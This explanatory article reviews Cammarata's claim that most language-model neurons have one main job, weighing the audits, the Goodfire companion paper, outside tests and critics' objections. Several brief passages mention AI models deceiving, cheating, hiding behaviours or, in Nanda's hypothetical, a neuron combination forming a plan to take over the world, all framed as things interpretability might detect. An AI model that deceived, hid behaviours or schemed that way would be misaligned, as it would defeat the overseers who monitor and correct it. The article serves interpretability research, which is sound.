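The most famous evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face. The V shape is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers more cases and a critic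 could refute it by finding V shapes that leave the neuron inactive.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

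He attributes most neurons that seem to have several meanings to a different process, which he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things, even though each step made sense.

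To test whether networks combine unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions simply covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. He blames the confusing last layer of the original on flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

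This is the strongest part of his case, because the two theories predict different results. But it concerns an image classifier, and language models have to represent far more concepts. Another way to compare the theories is to train networks from different random starting weights. Superposition predicts that the concepts combined in one neuron will often change from one network to another, while Cammarata's theory predicts that related meanings will keep appearing together.

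### What does "90% of neuron poles" mean?

Cammarata's preliminary estimate, based on audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. In a modern language model, each MLP neuron contributes

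activation × w

to the model's running calculation, where w is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to that neuron. A negative activation therefore pushes the calculation in the opposite direction from a positive one, and the two poles may have different jobs. This makes 90% of poles a weaker result than 90% of neurons. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would still have two jobs.

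The estimate also depends on judgement. Cammarata gives most weight to a neuron's strong activations, because its weak ones respond to more loosely related material. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether such a neuron has one job or several depends on where the auditor sets the activation threshold and how broadly she defines a job.

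The auditing tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It used only the text before each activation, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations occurred just before the word "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and thinks about 97% of those neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging only by their strong activations. He warns against treating any of these figures as precise.

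In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Based on a random sample of 500 neurons, he now thinks that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning.

| Year | Model | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% | Neurons that an automated method could explain, by its most generous measure |
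| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% | Neurons with one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% | Poles with one main job, often with offshoots |

The sample of 500 is large enough, because its margin of error of about 4 percentage points is far smaller than the difference between 1.7% and 70%. But the two figures measure different things. In 2023, researchers scored a written explanation by how well it predicted a neuron's activations, and an explanation can fail that test even if the neuron has one main meaning. Better AI tools also account for some of the increase. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to score the new explanations in the old way or apply the new standard to the old ones.

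### Reactions

Some of the praise was extravagant. One anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember the work as "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to rely more on outside tests, though it doesn't make the praise wrong.

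Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the examples Cammarata gives still look polysemantic. In the "do it yourself" example, learning how the neuron acquired its meanings makes it less mysterious, but a person who sees it active still has to find out which meaning applies.

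In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball writes that if interpretability were solved, developers could turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and monitor it for deception while people use it. He is hopeful about Cammarata's work but warns that Cammarata may be right about his breakthrough and wrong about what it means. He also recalls Olah's suggestion that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

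### The technical paper

The companion paper promised in Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is not an independent replication, because Cammarata co-wrote it and all its authors work at Goodfire. It also does not repeat the audit behind the 90% figure, which concerned a different model.

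The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. Qwen3.6 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the networks, called experts, in a layer. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. But a small average rise could hide large errors on a few unusual inputs, the cases that concern Hendrycks and Hiscott.

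They then studied what each neuron does, as well as which texts activate it, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes", and most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also compared neurons with random directions, a control that the illusion in BERT had shown to be important.

Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether other models could use it. The descriptions passed three tests:

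- A model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, measured against the most that the researchers considered repairable.
- A model used them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

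These tests are much more demanding than asking whether a label looks sensible, since each could have failed. But 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. She will flag nine or ten of the passages in which it fires and about 500 in which it doesn't, so about 98% of the passages she flags will be wrong.

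Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but conclude that a neuron's important activations have a few functions, which a short description can capture.

### Outside tests

Other researchers had found evidence that neurons were useful units before Cammarata published his essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. If this holds widely, researchers could sometimes avoid replacement models and the doubts about whether they match the original model.

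The closest outside test, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came on 23 November and examined what neurons add to a model's calculation. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

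In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their results support Cammarata's general view but do not confirm his 90%, because they measured something else. A neuron that always adds "John" can still respond to a wide range of inputs, so a researcher cannot predict when it will fire from its output alone.

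Individual neurons had mixed results in safety applications. Without labelled examples, they detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on such examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), checked whether Goodfire's result on sparsity held for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, because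 it has far more neurons in total.

So dense models may be considerably less sparse than the figure for Qwen3.6 suggests, and the amount to explain for each token grows with model size. This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one function, since a large model could have many neurons that are easy to interpret individually and still need a very long explanation.

### From neurons to a complete picture

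Nanda's most important objection is that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan.

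Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to understand as more of their neighbours are explained, because those neighbours limit what a neuron could be doing, much as crossing words limit the answer to a crossword clue. This would help researchers correct individual labels, but it would help them less to detect a plan that depends on an unusual combination of neurons, since every label could fit its neighbours on ordinary text.

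Neurons are also only part of a language model. Goodfire's descriptions cover MLP neurons, but attention layers control which information moves between tokens. Some concepts may be easier to understand as shapes than as single neurons. In *The world inside neural networks*, Goodfire itself argued that studying the geometry of activations could lead to a "holistic understanding" of models. For example, Haiku's count of the characters in a line lies along a curve that involves many units. A researcher who had labelled each unit correctly might still not notice that together they represent a count.

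The companion paper's test kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 active neurons for a single token. If each had a reliable one-sentence description, a person reading one every five seconds would need almost 18 hours to read them all, and would then have to work out how the neurons combined to produce one word.
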